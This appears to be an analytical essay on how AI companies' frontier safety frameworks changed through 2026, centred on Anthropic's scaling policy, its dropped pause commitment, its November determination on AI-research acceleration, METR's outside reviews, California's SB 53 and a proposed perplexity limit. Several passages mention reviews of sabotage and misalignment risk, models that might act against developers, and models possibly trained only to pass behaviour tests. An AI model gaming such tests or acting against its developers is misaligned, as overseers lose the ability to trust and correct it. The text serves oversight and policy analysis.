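Anthropic's changelog and Anthropic (2026), a web page listing updates to the policy, show how the rules developed:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Set AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards, and a pause if the safeguards weren't ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Made the threshold for AI that can copy itself and survive unaided a mere prompt for more testing; added a threshold for AI research |
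| 2.1 | March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold in two; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the commitment to pause; merged the AI research thresholds; introduced Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Explained that "double" refers to AI progress, not researchers' productivity |
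| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let Anthropic's oversight trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Ruled that steady or slowing progress doesn't count as acceleration, however much AI contributes |

The early policy did affect Anthropic's actions. In May 2025 the company activated ASL-3, which includes filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, although it wasn't sure that its models had reached the threshold. But it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard that same month. It said the danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, not from a few employees stealing a model. The argument is plausible but would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

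Even after a threshold triggered the promised safeguards, they left part of the danger uncovered for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this itself in its August 2026 Risk Report.

The AI research threshold changed most as models approached it. Until February 2026 it had two levels, and a model crossed the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic would then have had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks of misaligned goals to acceptable levels. On 10 February the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of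 the policy removed that level, along with the obligation to make the case, and kept only the higher one. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which did part of the work the obligation would have required.

### Why Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause

Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary, but version 3.0 of the policy removed that commitment.

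Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in a post on 24 February. It had found the thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. The unclear results gave it little evidence to present to governments or other companies, and the political climate had turned towards competition and growth. It also said that no company could put some of the safeguards in place alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that called the highest standard of security for AI models "currently not possible".

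Anthropic's broader argument was that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. Version 3.0 therefore separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to stop most governments from stealing a model moved into the recommendations for the industry.

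Anthropic kept two conditional promises to delay development and deployment. The first applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second applies if every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong case that its model is safe, and Anthropic can't yet match them. Neither promise applies in a close race between companies with doubtful safeguards, the case people worry about most. Anthropic says it remains free to pause anyway.

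Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, found the change less drastic than it looked. Even the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor, and the second broadened this to any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, but they thought that dropping the promise made it more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the promise would have attracted much more scrutiny than acknowledging high risk in a report and justifying the release. They also complained that Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was binding, and argued that a company that blames the lack of regulation should campaign harder for it.

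On balance they preferred the new policy, because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They also reported the argument for it that a company has a reason not to declare any threshold passed if doing so means a very expensive pause. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, led the policy's rewrite.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. It rated models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower.

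In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the scale to two levels, High and Critical, and replaced autonomy with AI self-improvement. A model reaches Critical in self-improvement if, for example, it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling of the pace, so the same progress could meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. OpenAI's leaders make the decisions, with advice from an internal safety group. OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later, Anthropic rewrote its own policy around competition.

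Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which sets "critical capability levels" and uses earlier warning tests meant to leave time to prepare a response. In a February 2025 revision, the company said that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers took similar steps. It revised the framework again that September, adding harmful manipulation to its list of dangers. OpenAI, with access to much the same research, had reached the opposite conclusion in April and dropped persuasion from its list.

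All three companies therefore made their safeguards depend partly on what rivals do. If each waits for the others, the conditions may never be met. Competition didn't prevent every slowdown, however. Cotra noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward, after that summer's break-ins by AI agents. OpenAI had also said in August that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for hacking, so its framework may have contributed to its slowdown.

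### The determination of November 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell its shares to the public. A company doing this has to warn investors about risks, and they can sue it over important errors or omissions. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 2 November, and a further amendment followed eight days later. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the three versions. (The newsletter credits a bot as co-author, but Cotra independently quotes the key phrase from the 2 November version.) The positions changed quickly:

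| Date | Source | Position on the AI research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic's original filing | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had failed to notice an earlier acceleration in time |
| 5 November | METR's review | It was plausible that Anthropic had already crossed it by 15 July |
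| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met it |

In the second amendment, Anthropic based its determination on its general pace of progress and its expectations for future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones. In the system card, the safety document released with Mythos 5.2 a day earlier, Anthropic judged that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff. The two documents are compatible because the amendment concerns the pace of improvement from one model to the next, and the policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling that it expects. The company can therefore meet the threshold before any single model does.

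There is a good reason to let companies rely on expectations. A faster trend shows up in test scores only after the research that caused it is finished, so a company that waits for the scores will always be late. Anthropic admitted in its filing that much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators". But outsiders can't check an expectation without seeing the forecasts behind it, and Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

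Measurements did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 *Risk Report* that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures. The public statement was literally true, but readers would probably have taken it to mean a factor well below two. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

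METR estimated in autumn that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The threshold of 2 is in the middle of that range, so careful people could disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in this assessment, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, and Anthropic said the same four days later.

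Little seems to have changed. Anthropic told investors that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The policy's plan for this threshold includes ambitious security projects, logs of all important AI development, systematic tests of the models' behaviour, and Risk Reports with outside review. Some of this was already under way, and none of it requires a pause. Anthropic has promised to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon reach the same point, which is unlikely while OpenAI and Google are releasing strong models of their own. It has also promised to delay if every competitor that would soon reach that point has strong safeguards that Anthropic can't yet match. The determination alone doesn't show that either condition has been met.

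Anthropic also wants to cross this threshold, unlike the one for biological weapons. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic warns in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts the pace METR found with public calls by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow down. Amodei's position is consistent because he wants the whole industry to slow down, but it means his company's own threshold does very little to restrain it.

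### What outside judges could see

METR has checked Anthropic's assessments several times in 2026. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and coarse to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

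*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the danger that a model might act against its developers. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had been low in July, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither, but the reviewers had worked only from the company's own report.

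Outside evaluators' access improved that month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to its employees', and said that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors. Confidentiality is a fair concern, but without that evidence the public has to trust METR's judgement, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's but does not prove METR's conclusions.

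METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows what an outside reviewer can add. METR could point out that "less than 2" meant 1.97 only because it had seen the private report. But METR cannot declare that a threshold has been passed or order anyone to act. Cotra doubts that auditors can do much more yet, because companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. She also notes that training may have taught models only to do well on tests of their behaviour.

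An outside verdict would also matter more if it triggered a fixed consequence. But as Williams and Freund explain, the company would then have a reason to avoid the verdict. Anthropic's November determination fits their argument. The company relied on a forecast to announce that it had met its most serious threshold for AI research, before any model clearly had. The announcement had few consequences for Anthropic at the time, and it might have been slower to make it if the old pause had still applied. A fixed consequence therefore works best if someone other than the company decides when it applies.

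### SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers that materially change their framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

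*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. New York and Illinois have passed or drafted similar frameworks. The paper says California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models and will have to respond to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research.

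The law makes it harder to abandon a threshold quietly, but it doesn't set the threshold or require a pause. A company can comply by writing a weak framework and following it. Anthropic also covers its legal duties in a separate document, so breaking a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy isn't necessarily breaking the law. The fines are small for a company that, by Mowshowitz's count, has $131 billion on hand. Securities law may have had more effect in November, since investors learned of the determination from a filing, and Anthropic could have been liable for omitting it.

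### Limits based on perplexity

A threshold that is easier to measure would leave less room for dispute. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and that the idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

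To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text and records the probability p that it assigned to each word before seeing it:

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

Perplexity measures how unsure a model is when it predicts a text, so a better model has a lower perplexity. If a model gives the three words of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Two laboratories that test the same model on the same text in the same way should get the same perplexity, but they could disagree about what counts as "dramatic acceleration".

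Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

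Perplexity is a proxy, as chess was. Kaplan's objection resembles the one people made after Deep Blue, except that he raised it before anyone had agreed to the limit. A limit based on several measures, including some of how well models complete long tasks, would be harder to evade. But someone would have to decide what to do when the measures disagreed, which would bring back much of the ambiguity.

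### When a threshold should change

Keeping a bad threshold also does harm. If a threshold is too low, the company has to spend money and attention on the wrong danger, and its staff learn to treat crossing the threshold as a formality. Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required stronger safeguards for a model with fairly modest abilities to copy itself and survive unaided, but the company later decided that such a model would not need them. Companies wrote these rules before anyone had seen the systems they were meant to govern, so they probably got some of them wrong.

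There is also a reasonable argument for the July 2026 change to the AI research threshold. If AI progress would have slowed to half its old rate as good ideas ran out, but help from AI kept it at the old rate, progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without that help, but no faster than before. Anthropic wants the threshold to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, which would not include steady progress like this. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

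The timing still gives outsiders a reason to look closely. The August Risk Report assessed the company's models on 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect, and METR later found it plausible that the company had crossed even the revised threshold by then. Downgrading a test is legitimate when people have learned something about what it measures, but a company close to a threshold that would be burdensome to cross will easily believe it has learned something that justifies the change.

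A simple safeguard would be for a company to judge the same model by the old and new wording and publish both results. If they agree, the revision only made the rule clearer. If the model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, the company has to explain why the danger it described no longer needs the response it promised. This would not be difficult for Anthropic, which keeps its earlier policies online. The most interesting case would be whether Claude Mythos 5.2 could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, the threshold Anthropic removed in February. The current policy does not require the company to answer that.
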